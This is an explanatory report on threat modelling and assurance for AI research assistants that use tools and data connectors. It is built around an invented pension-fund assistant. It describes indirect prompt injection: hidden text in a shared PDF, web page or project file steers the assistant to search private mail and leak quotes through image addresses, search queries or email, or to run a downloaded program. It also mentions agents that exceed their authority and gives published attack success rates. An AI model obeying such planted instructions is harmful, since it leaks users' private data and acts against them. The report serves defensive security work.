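# Threat modelling and assurance for AI research assistants with tools and data connectors

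## What are AI research assistants, threat models and assurance?

An AI research assistant is software that takes a question, retrieves material from the web and private data stores, and writes a report on what it finds. It is built around a language model, a program that processes text as word pieces called tokens and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Commercial examples include OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, which can visit hundreds of web pages within minutes to tens of minutes, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

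Most of these systems only read the web, so they can do harm mainly through misleading reports. Recent products also send email, fill in forms and write code, which gives attackers more to exploit. When a plain chatbot fails, it produces bad text. *Agent-Fence* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in assistants with tools, lists what a compromised one can do instead: call privileged functions, leak secrets, run up costs, or corrupt the stored memory that its later work depends on.

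Security engineers apply two established practices to AI research assistants. Threat modelling means working out in advance what could go wrong and what to do about it. Assurance means providing evidence that the system meets the security claims made about it. Both start with a clear understanding of the system's parts.

### The pension-fund assistant

In an invented example, an analyst at a pension fund uses an assistant to prepare notes on investments. The assistant can search the web and open pages, search the analyst's mailbox and the fund's document store, and send email in the analyst's name. Its report appears in the analyst's browser, with links and images.

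| Kind of part | In the example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Web pages | Anyone can publish one, and on many sites anyone can edit one |
| Untrusted input | Incoming email | Anyone with the analyst's address can send it |
| Untrusted input | Documents shared by outsiders | Fund managers and brokers write them |
| Private store | Mailbox | It holds fee quotes and negotiations |
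| Private store | Document store | It holds investment memos and contracts |
| Outward channel | Search queries and opened web addresses | The search company sees the queries, and a site's owner sees the addresses opened there |
| Outward channel | Sent email | It can reach any address |
| Outward channel | Links and images in the report | The server behind each one receives whatever its address contains |

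The mailbox holds private messages and also receives messages from strangers. The document store holds the fund's own memos alongside files from outsiders. A single search can therefore return both a secret and an attacker's text.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against this combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating outward. An attacker can trick a system that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. The pension-fund assistant has all three because the analyst's job requires them.

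### One request, step by step

Suppose the analyst asks for a two-page note comparing the fees an infrastructure fund now publishes with the fees its manager quoted last spring.

The analyst's question goes first to the orchestrator, the ordinary software around the model. The orchestrator assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the question and any relevant memory. A tool is a function that the orchestrator can run for the model, such as searching mail or opening a page. Memory consists of notes from earlier sessions, which the orchestrator stores and adds to later inputs.

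The model then generates tokens. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format for its gpt-oss models, describes how a tool call works. The model writes a message that names a function and gives its arguments, followed by a special token at which the orchestrator stops generation. So far the model has only written text, in this case the name of the mail-search function and the name of the fund manager. The orchestrator then runs the search, appends the result to the same token sequence under the tool's name, and runs the model again on the whole sequence. An assistant can therefore do only what its orchestrator will carry out, and any limit that must hold regardless of what the model writes belongs in the orchestrator or beyond it.

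The mail search runs through a connector, a packaged link to an outside service. The connector holds an access token, a string of characters that represents permission the analyst has granted. This is unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes. The mail service checks the access token and allows the actions covered by its scopes, such as "read mail". The access token does not need to be included in the model's input.

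Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a host application that runs the model and keeps the conversation, and separate servers that each offer a set of tools. The host has one client for each server, and no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. The host corresponds to the orchestrator in this report, and a client together with its server corresponds to a connector. Since the version of 28 July 2026, every request is self-contained and carries the tool's name in a header, so a network gateway can use the header to allow or refuse a call (Model Context Protocol release post, 2026).

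Connectors have become easy to add. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 MCP servers in the company's directory, and administrators can now switch on a connector for a whole organisation at once. Each connector involves more parties. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists the user, the host, clients, servers, authorization servers and the databases or internal services behind them, often across several organisations. The Model Context Protocol's specification requires hosts to get the user's consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this.

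In the pension fund example, the mail search has returned last spring's quote. The model next issues a web search that includes the fund's name, then a call to open a page, then a call to fetch a fee schedule that the manager shared as a PDF. Such a session involves tens to hundreds of retrieval rounds, according to Luo and colleagues. What the model has already read influences each new query, so a page the analyst never chose can affect which page the model opens next. The queries also reveal to the search company that somebody is looking into this fund.

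Finally, the model writes the note, and the analyst's browser renders it, turning marked-up text into headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the browser normally requests it from the server named in the picture's address, without waiting for a click. If the address contains private data, the request sends that data to the server, so data can still leak after the model has finished writing.

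### Why instructions and data have no hard border

In that request, the model received the developer's instructions, the question, the old email, the web page and the PDF as one sequence of tokens, divided by role markers. The harmony format has five roles. When instructions conflict, OpenAI gives system messages the highest priority, followed by developer, user and assistant messages, then tool results. The orchestrator sets the markers, and because they have their own token IDs, it can prevent text on a web page from being encoded as one.

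The format uses markers to separate pieces of text, but the model processes the markers and the text between them by the same computation. The model tends to defer to the ranking because of its training, and no separate mechanism inside it enforces this.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly a model registers the markers. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. With correct markers, the classifier assigned passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning.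 The average was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text.

The wording had more effect than the label. A classifier's reading is only indirect evidence of behaviour, and the gardening conversation is a single case, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. The pattern would be expected if the model infers a text's standing largely from how it sounds.

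Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. They prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data to the database separately, so that it cannot interpret the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

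Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection because he saw the same fault in both, the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix. Their views are closer than they seem, since Willison also holds that nobody yet knows how to prevent these attacks with complete reliability.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

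Indirect prompt injection is the attack that exploits the missing border. Someone with no access to the assistant places instructions in content that it will later process, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. (In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model.)

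At the pension fund, the fee schedule could carry an attack. Suppose its author has added text too pale for the analyst to notice, with instructions for any assistant to look up rival managers' quotes and put them into a web address. The analyst asks only for a fee comparison. After the document search returns the PDF, the model runs a mail search that nobody at the fund wanted, then opens an address containing the quotes. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the success rate of attacks ranged from near zero to 70%, depending on the model and on how the attacker had written the text.

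Every call in that chain carries a valid access token. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks it into using it for them. The name comes from a paper. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The staff had given Tymshare's compiler the right to write files in its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler overwrote it, and the billing information was lost.

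Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its user and its own licence, rather than to the code that wrote the output, which was correct when it was written. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file then has none to pass to the compiler.

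The assistant is in a similar position, since its connectors carry the analyst's authority while a stranger's text supplies the request. Hardy's compiler could distinguish the user's file name from its own because they arrived by different routes, but a language model receives the analyst's instructions and the stranger's text in the same input. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and the damage of an attack, chiefly through ordinary software that limits what the system can do. He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

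### Threat modelling

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. It rests on four questions, which a team puts to itself:

- What is the team working on?
- What could go wrong with it?
- What will the team do about those problems?
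- Was the work good enough?

People often change the first question to "What are we building?". Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, objects that this pulls a team into analysing everything that already exists, when the part it is working on now is the easiest to change. The objection applies to the pension fund, which did not build the model and cannot alter it. The fund is working on the things it does decide: which connectors to switch on, with which scopes, and whether reports may load images from outside servers.

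Answering the second question requires three terms. *Appendix C Glossary of Terms*, from the security-framework body HITRUST, reproduces NIST's definition of an asset as anything of value to the organisation. The fund's assets include the contents of both stores, the accuracy of the report, the analyst's reputation, which outgoing mail can harm, and the fund's investment intentions, which search queries can reveal. An adversary is a person or group with a goal and certain means of reaching it. For example, a manager who wants to see rivals' quotes can share documents, while a promoter who wants a favourable report may only be able to publish web pages. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties trusted to different degrees. The fee schedule crosses one when it enters the document store from outside, and the report crosses another when a trustee reads it as the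 fund's own conclusion.

A threat model also has assumptions, which determine the risks it can identify. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes a benign but fallible agent, attackers who can reach it only through untrusted inputs, and infrastructure that works as designed. It attributes the risk to tools with more authority than the task needs. These assumptions fit the poisoned fee schedule, but they exclude a faulty connector and a model that oversteps its instructions with no attacker involved. A fund worried about either would have to add it to the threat model.

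For the third question, Shostack lists four ways to respond to a risk: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer it. Blocking outside images in reports eliminates one route but makes the reports look somewhat worse. Removing web search would eliminate another, but the assistant would lose most of its usefulness to the analyst. The fund might therefore accept that the search company sees its queries, and record why.

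### Assurance

Answering the fourth question requires a judgement, which assurance justifies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a system meets, or will meet, a claim about its security or privacy. It notes that assurance is typically relative to specific claims and comes from methods that generate credible evidence.

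Assurance concerns the reasons someone has for believing that a system is secure. A system can be secure even when its users lack such reasons. For example, a small supplier might build an assistant that can read only public filings and cannot send anything, but never test it or document how it works. The assistant may be secure, but the risk officer at a fund using it has no grounds for relying on it.

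A certificate can also be sound but cover a claim that does not matter to the user. For example, an evaluator may have good evidence that a product correctly encrypts traffic between the assistant and the document store. That does not show whether a hidden passage in a PDF could cause the assistant to send the store's contents to a stranger, since the stolen text would also travel over an encrypted connection. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating products against stated security requirements, and buyers likewise have to check which requirements a certificate covers.

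Under an older NIST definition in the same glossary, adequate security includes functions that perform correctly, protection against unintentional errors, and resistance to deliberate penetration. If analysts are satisfied with an assistant after a month of use, that is some evidence for the first two but very little for the third, because perhaps nobody attacked it during that month.

At the pension fund, a claim worth gathering evidence for would therefore name the asset, the adversary and the channel. For example, the fund could claim that no text from the mailbox or document store leaves the fund in a web or image address, even when an outsider has written one of the documents the assistant reads. An evaluator can look for the software that blocks such addresses, try to get past it, and report the result. The claim does not cover sent email or the accuracy of the fee comparison, which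 need separate claims and evidence.

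## How is a threat model for such an assistant drawn up?

To draw up a threat model, a team works from a diagram of the system to a list of threats, and from the list to controls that someone can test. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) describes the start of the work: identify the processes, the data stores, the flows between them and the outside parties, then derive the threats. For an assistant with connectors, the whole procedure has seven steps:

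1. Draw the data flows, with an arrow for everything that moves between two components.
2. Mark the trust boundaries that the arrows cross.
3. List the assets and state a security goal for each.
4. State what each attacker can do and what each one knows.
5. Enumerate the threats.
6. Rank them by likelihood and severity.
7. Give each threat a control and a test, or record who accepted the risk.

The pension fund's diagram has the orchestrator in the middle. Arrows connect it to the analyst, the model, the stored memory, the search company, the websites it opens and the connectors for mail and documents. Two more arrows are easy to forget. One runs from the analyst's browser to the outside servers that supply images for the report. The other runs into the document store from the fund managers and brokers who share files. Without that arrow, the store looks purely internal and the diagram doesn't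 show how the poisoned fee schedule could get in.

Microsoft's *Understand threat modeling* lists the usual places for a boundary: where privilege levels change, and between networks, processes and physical locations. A team that looked only there would find the boundary between the orchestrator and the mail service, but could easily miss the one inside the model's input, between the analyst's question and the manager's PDF.

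### A ready-made model for research assistants

Luo and colleagues developed a threat model for this kind of system alongside a review of 34 studies. They divide the assistant's work into four stages. During retrieval, the assistant issues queries and fetches pages. During planning, it splits the question into smaller ones and decides what to look up next. During evidence integration, it weighs sources and settles conflicts between them, and during report generation, it writes the text and citations. Retrieval and evidence integration are separate because fetching a bad page and relying on it are different failures.

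They place five trust boundaries around and inside these stages:

- **B1** lies between the user and the assistant, since a user's request may itself be malicious.
- **B2** lies between the assistant and the search engines and web pages it uses. It is the widest boundary and the one that researchers have studied most.
- **B3** covers the slots in a list of search results, where an advertiser or a compromised search service can insert entries, and the outsiders who can see the queries.
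- **B4** lies between evidence integration and planning, because what the assistant has read determines what it searches for next.
- **B5** lies between the report and the people or programs that act on it.

The security goals fall into six classes. Integrity of evidence means that credible sources support the report's conclusions. Fairness of ranking means that the companies being compared cannot buy or engineer their place in it. Luo and colleagues treat fairness as a special case of integrity, but list it separately because the commercial incentive is so strong. Safety means that the assistant does not turn a harmful request into a usable harmful report. Control-flow integrity means that its plans and tool calls follow the user's intent. Confidentiality covers private documents and the research interests that a user's queries can reveal. The last class, availability and cost, means that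 nobody can make the assistant's research endless or needlessly expensive.

Attacker levels run from C0 to C6. For each level, the table adds an example from the pension fund and the number of studies that considered that level. Some studies considered more than one level.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Example at the pension fund | Studies (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: the failure needs no attacker | The note cites a fee document that does not exist | 1 |
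| C1 | Publish web pages | A promoter puts up a flattering review of a fund | 23 |
| C2 | Edit pages that belong to others | The promoter changes an encyclopedia entry | 3 |
| C3 | Insert entries into search results | A compromised search service adds the promoter's page to every list | 2 |
| C4 | Submit requests to the assistant | An employee asks for a report it should refuse to write | 5 |
| C5 | Watch queries or network traffic | The search company infers which fund the analyst is considering | 2 |
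| C6 | Control a search service, page fetcher, tool server or sub-agent | A connector's supplier returns altered documents | 0 |

The levels work better as kinds of access than as the intended ranking from weakest to strongest. A C1 publisher never sees a query but can change what the assistant reads, which is beyond a C5 observer, who can read every query but change nothing. Luo and colleagues also conclude that the type of access matters more than its strength, since a small edit to a page that assistants already retrieve can achieve more than many new pages.

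The last column shows how much attention researchers have paid to each attacker, not how dangerous each one is. The zero beside C6 means that none of these studies tested a supply-chain attack, although every connector the fund adds brings another supplier. Confidentiality was a goal in only four studies, and cost in one. Only nine involved the planning stage. That gap led Luo and colleagues to run their own experiment, in which planted pages introduced an invented measure of quality. None of the 34 studies carried out a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial research product.

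An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their capabilities. An attacker who publishes a web page usually doesn't know the user's question, the model or its instructions, and cannot inspect the search engine's ranking. Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should report these assumptions about the attacker with every attack success rate, because the rates are not comparable without them.

The pension fund has to extend this model's boundaries and attacker levels, since Luo and colleagues wrote it mainly for assistants that read the web. None of the five boundaries separates the assistant from a mailbox, a document store or a tool that sends email. The attacker levels leave out the fund manager who shares a PDF. That manager resembles a C1 publisher but knows who will read the document, roughly when, and probably what the analyst will ask about it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review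 of attacks on language-model systems with tools, adds two attackers the fund should consider: an insider who can change the assistant's settings, and an outsider who has taken over a service the assistant trusts, such as an email account.

### Ordering threats by stage or by boundary

*Agent-Fence* sorts attacks by the trust boundary they cross. Its 14 classes include attacks through retrieved text, stored memory, tool selection and messages that delegate work between agents. They also include authorization confusion, in which an agent follows instructions from someone with no right to give them, and denial of wallet, in which an attacker runs up the bill.

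The paper also tests the classes on eight types of agent, including two research agents, a coding agent and several general frameworks. All eight ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so that differences between them would come from their design. The tasks came from 91 questions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. The testers introduced each attack gradually over a long conversation. They excluded ordinary mistakes and recorded a security break only when the log showed a forbidden or unsafe tool call, an action on the wrong party's authority, a corrupted goal or memory, or a wrong answer traceable to the attack.

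The average break rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT, and wrong answers made up only 18% of the breaks. According to the paper, denial of wallet was the worst class, at 0.62, followed by authorization confusion at 0.54, while prompt injection was below 0.20.

These rates are a poor basis for ranking threats because they conflict with the paper's own table of results. The table marks all eight agents as breaking under direct prompt injection in at least 30% of runs, yet the reported average is below 0.20. For authorization confusion, it marks only one agent at that level. Even if that agent broke every time and the other seven broke in just under 30% of runs, the average would be (1 + 7 × 0.30) / 8, or about 0.39, well short of the reported 0.54. Luo and colleagues use the denial-of-wallet result to argue that researchers neglect the most serious risk. By their count of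 studies, researchers do neglect it, but better data are needed to show that it is the most serious.

The classification is still useful, as the fee schedule with hidden instructions shows. Sorting by boundary identifies it as an indirect prompt injection that enters through the document connector, so the fund can see where a check could go and who is responsible for it. Sorting by stage separates the problems the same PDF causes as the work proceeds. It takes up space in the model's input at retrieval, can prompt an unwanted search of the mailbox at planning, and can put a rival's quote into an image address at report generation. Each effect leaves different traces and does different damage, so the fund needs a separate test for each. Luo and colleagues call the two orderings complementary, and a practical threat model can use boundaries to place controls and stages to plan tests.

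### STRIDE, applied to the mail connector

STRIDE is a set of six threat classes that Microsoft's engineers use to list threats. Microsoft used to ask trainees to brainstorm threats from a diagram, and found that this worked much better with some structure. Each class corresponds to the failure of a security property defined in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*. Integrity, for example, means that only appropriate people change data, and only in appropriate ways. Under Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, engineers go through the classes for each element of the data-flow diagram and for its interactions with other elements.

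Here is the result for one element, the connector through which the assistant searches the analyst's mailbox and sends email.

| Threat class | Property that fails | Example | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | Authentication | A thief copies the access token and reads mail as the analyst | The mail service accepts the token only from the connector | Present a copy of the token from another machine |
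| Tampering: changing data without authorisation | Integrity | Someone alters search results on their way to the orchestrator | The connection detects changes in transit | Alter a response and see whether the connector rejects it |
| Repudiation: denying an action | Nonrepudiation | The analyst denies sending an email, and the mail log shows only the analyst's name | The orchestrator keeps a record of its own send calls | Send one email by hand and one through the assistant, then tell them apart from the records |
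| Information disclosure: seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | A search for one manager also returns personnel mail | The token covers selected folders only | Search for a marker phrase in an excluded folder |
| Denial of service: overwhelming the system | Availability | Repeated searches use up the mail service's quota, and the analyst loses access too | The orchestrator limits calls per session | Try to exceed the limit |
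| Elevation of privilege: having permissions one should not have | Authorization | A connector with permission to read mail also manages to send it | The mail service checks the scope on every call | Call the send function with a read-only token |

STRIDE works well for a connector because a connector is mostly ordinary software. Stolen tokens, excessive scopes and missing logs are familiar faults with known remedies. The tests in the table give the same result whichever model the assistant runs on, so the fund can repeat them after each update.

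This method works less well when a component follows instructions in the text it reads. Suppose a broker emails the analyst a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it and forwards a contract. This involves no spoofing, because the broker used a real name and account, and no tampering, because nobody altered the message. The connector had permission to read and send mail, and its records are accurate. Every check in the table therefore passes, even though the assistant has sent the contract outside the fund.

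A team can fit this attack into STRIDE after the fact. The leak of the contract is information disclosure, and the stranger's text gaining the analyst's authority could be called elevation of privilege. But going through the mail connector class by class would not lead the team to the attack, because the classes concern who may access what, and everyone's access was authorized. The failure happened in the model, which treated a message as a request. A slanted but accurate web page is even harder to classify, because its author has every right to publish it.

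The remedy is to also ask, for each element that supplies text to the model, what the assistant could do if it followed that text as an instruction. Dehghantanha recommends assuming that the assistant may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and treating its output like code from an untrusted programmer, which other software must check before running. On the diagram, this means drawing an arrow from every source of text to every tool available in the same session. Dehghantanha then draws each attack as a chain from the attacker's content to the damage, labels each link with the technique and its preconditions, and marks where a defence could break the chain.

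### Lists of known threats

Published lists of threats help a team find those it missed when working from its own diagram. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, maintains two lists that apply to research assistants.

Its list for language-model applications appeared in a new edition in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

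1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Hidden context exposure concerns the standing instructions and tool descriptions that the user never sees. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this material, to keep passwords and access tokens out of it, and never to rely on it alone to enforce permissions. The pension fund therefore adds the standing instructions to its list of assets. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the index used for document search, where poor separation of customers' data can let one customer infer what is in another's files.

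The companion list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), covers systems that act. Its entries are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of the ten. The fund can set aside code execution and communication between agents, since its assistant does neither. Memory poisoning stays because a planted note could influence research weeks later. Exploitation of human trust also stays, since a polished explanation could persuade the analyst to approve something harmful. The entry on rogue agents covers an assistant that exceeds its authority with no attacker involved.

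MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's purpose, such as gaining entry, staying in the system or taking data out, and includes case studies. One technique Dehghantanha takes from it is the self-replicating prompt, which makes a model copy the same instructions into its output, where another system may read them. ATLAS describes the sequence of moves an attacker makes, whereas an OWASP entry describes a kind of weakness to check for, so ATLAS suits people who plan attack exercises or decide what to look for in logs. Teams can use the two together because the 2026 OWASP list includes a mapping to ATLAS and eight other frameworks.

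Ken Huang published MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in 2025 to address gaps he saw in how STRIDE and other older methods handle AI agents. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. A team looks for threats within each layer and then for attacks that pass from one to another. The evaluation and observability layer is a useful reminder that an attacker may tamper with the logs or tests. The fund controls only some of these layers, so the exercise mostly produces questions for the supplier about the model and its hosting.

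### Counting the ways private data can leak

Willison's lethal trifecta is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating outward. A leak needs all three, so the fund can list the possible leaks by combining each untrusted input that could carry an attacker's text with each private store and each outward channel. The assistant has three untrusted inputs, two private stores and three outward channels, and a single session can combine any of them, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths. On one path, a web page causes the assistant to search the mailbox and put a fee quote into an image address. On another, a shared PDF causes it to email an investment memo to a stranger.

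The count shows what each restriction achieves:

| Design | Inputs | Stores | Channels | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as described | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Without sent email | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Without sent email, and with remote links and images blocked | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Without any mail connector | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The six paths that remain after both restrictions all run through search queries and the web addresses the assistant opens, which it needs for web research.

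Removing the mail connector eliminates more paths than the other two restrictions together, because the connector supplies an input, a store and a channel. Removing it also makes the fee comparison impossible, since last spring's quote is in the mailbox. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, that also combined all three. It could read public messages that an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish changes that exposed the private material.

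According to Willison, vendors usually respond to such attacks by blocking the route by which data could leave, which corresponds to the second and third rows of the table. Users who combine tools from different suppliers do not get that protection, because no single vendor sees the whole setup. He advises them to avoid having all three elements at once, which in the fund's terms means that one of the three numbers has to be zero.

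The total depends on how the team divides the system. If the team counted search queries and opened addresses as separate channels, the original assistant would have 24 paths. The total is therefore useful only for comparing designs divided in the same way.

The count also gives every path equal weight, although paths differ in likelihood and severity. A fund manager who shares a PDF can expect the assistant to read it, whereas someone who writes an obscure web page may wait for years. A single email can carry a whole contract, while a web address has room for much less text, though an attacker may manage to send several. Some leaks need no untrusted input, as when the search company works out the fund's plans from legitimate queries. The count also omits the many harms that are not leaks, such as a misleading comparison, an embarrassing email in the analyst's name or a large bill, so a design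 with zero paths could still produce a bad investment.

### Ranking threats and choosing controls

Ranking threats by incident records can mislead. OWASP (2026) says that it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for the new list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first for the third year running, but would have missed the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few clear cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but there would also be few recorded cases if attackers seldom tried or victims seldom noticed.

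The fund can judge likelihood better from its own circumstances, by asking who would gain from an attack, whether that person can reach the assistant, and how much they know. For severity, it can ask how much harm the worst realistic outcome would do and whether anyone could reverse it. The fund might arrive at the following ranking.

| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
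| A manager's PDF causes the assistant to put rivals' quotes into an image address | Medium | High | The report viewer loads no images from outside servers | Place a marker phrase in the mailbox and a test document in the store, then check for outgoing requests |
| A web page causes the assistant to put private facts into search queries | Medium | High | The orchestrator restricts web searches once the assistant has read private material | Look for the marker phrase in the outgoing queries |
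| A promoter's pages distort the comparison | High | Medium | The analyst checks decisive figures against official filings | Plant a false fee in a copy of a web page and see whether it reaches the final note |
| A page keeps the assistant researching indefinitely | Low | Low | The orchestrator stops at a spending limit | Give it a task that would exceed the limit |
| The search company infers the fund's interests | High | Low | None: the chief investment officer accepts the risk | Review the decision each year against a sample of queries |

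All four controls are outside the model. This fits OWASP's advice, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, to design the surrounding system assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model.

The fund has to revisit the diagram whenever it adds a connector, even one that looks harmless. A calendar connector would add an input, because strangers can send invitations; a store, because the entries reveal whom the fund is meeting; and a channel, because an outgoing invitation can carry text to any address. The number of leak paths would rise from 18 to 4 × 3 × 4 = 48.

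## How can text the assistant reads give it orders?

Every leak path in that count begins when the model treats a stranger's text as a request. Greshake and colleagues first described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They showed that Bing's chat assistant would follow instructions hidden in a web page the user had open. Until then, most discussion of prompt injection had been about what a user types.

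### From planted text to a tool call

The attack has five steps: an attacker plants instructions in a text, and the assistant retrieves the text, reads it, obeys the instructions and makes a tool call. Suppose a promoter wants to know what fees the pension fund's other managers charge. The promoter publishes a page about infrastructure funds and hides a passage in it telling any AI assistant to look up fee quotes in the mailbox and include them in its next web search.

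The promoter can easily put instructions on a page, but getting the assistant to open that page rather than thousands of others is harder. The promoter therefore fills the visible part with words an analyst's question would probably contain. Search tools for document stores often return only the passages closest in meaning to the query, so an attacker has to put the instructions next to text that matches.

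At the reading step, the orchestrator converts the page into a format the model can process, and that format affects how often the model follows injected instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 different injections from real web pages, gave the pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML (the page's code), 1.1% on a snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% on the server's raw response. Plain text does worst because removing the code also removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Raw responses had the lowest rate, but they were so long that about a quarter of those runs ended in an error.

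At the obedience step, the model adds the stranger's request to its own plan. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to set up a popular software project. The project's introductory file contains an instruction for the AI to download and run a program. The model writes the command, and the orchestrator executes it. Dehghantanha blames two faults, trust in retrieved content and a tool that runs without checks. Adding those checks would stop the attack even if the model obeyed.

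Most published attack success rates cover only the last three steps, because the tester plants the text directly in something the assistant will read. These rates are therefore more realistic for a PDF the analyst asked for than for an obscure web page.

### How AgentDojo tests an assistant

Many later results use AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates four settings with working tools: an office suite, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has a list of ordinary user tasks and a list of attacker's goals, such as sending money to a particular account. The tester pairs every task with every goal in the same setting:

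(40 × 6) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) + (21 × 5) = 629 test cases

In each bracket, the first number is the count of user tasks, 97 in total, and the second is the count of attacker's goals. The attack text is always in data that a tool returns while the assistant works on the user's task, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated bank or mailbox to see whether the transfer or message went through, so no model has to judge the outcome.

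AgentDojo reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the assistant completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes during an attack without carrying out the attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. A defence that makes the assistant refuse everything would achieve a perfect attack success rate of zero, but both utility measures would also be zero.

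AgentDojo's weak point is the attack text. It comes with a few standard attacks, and researchers can write their own. If they test a new defence only against the standard ones, a low attack success rate may simply mean that nobody tried an attack the defence wasn't built to stop.

### Success rates in 2026

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red, trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October score for the successor model, which implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded.

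According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down the results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the July card for Claude Opus 5, which includes a test by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's two Gemini 4 models did best on it, with Anthropic's models close behind.

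| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions in material from a tool | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
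| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
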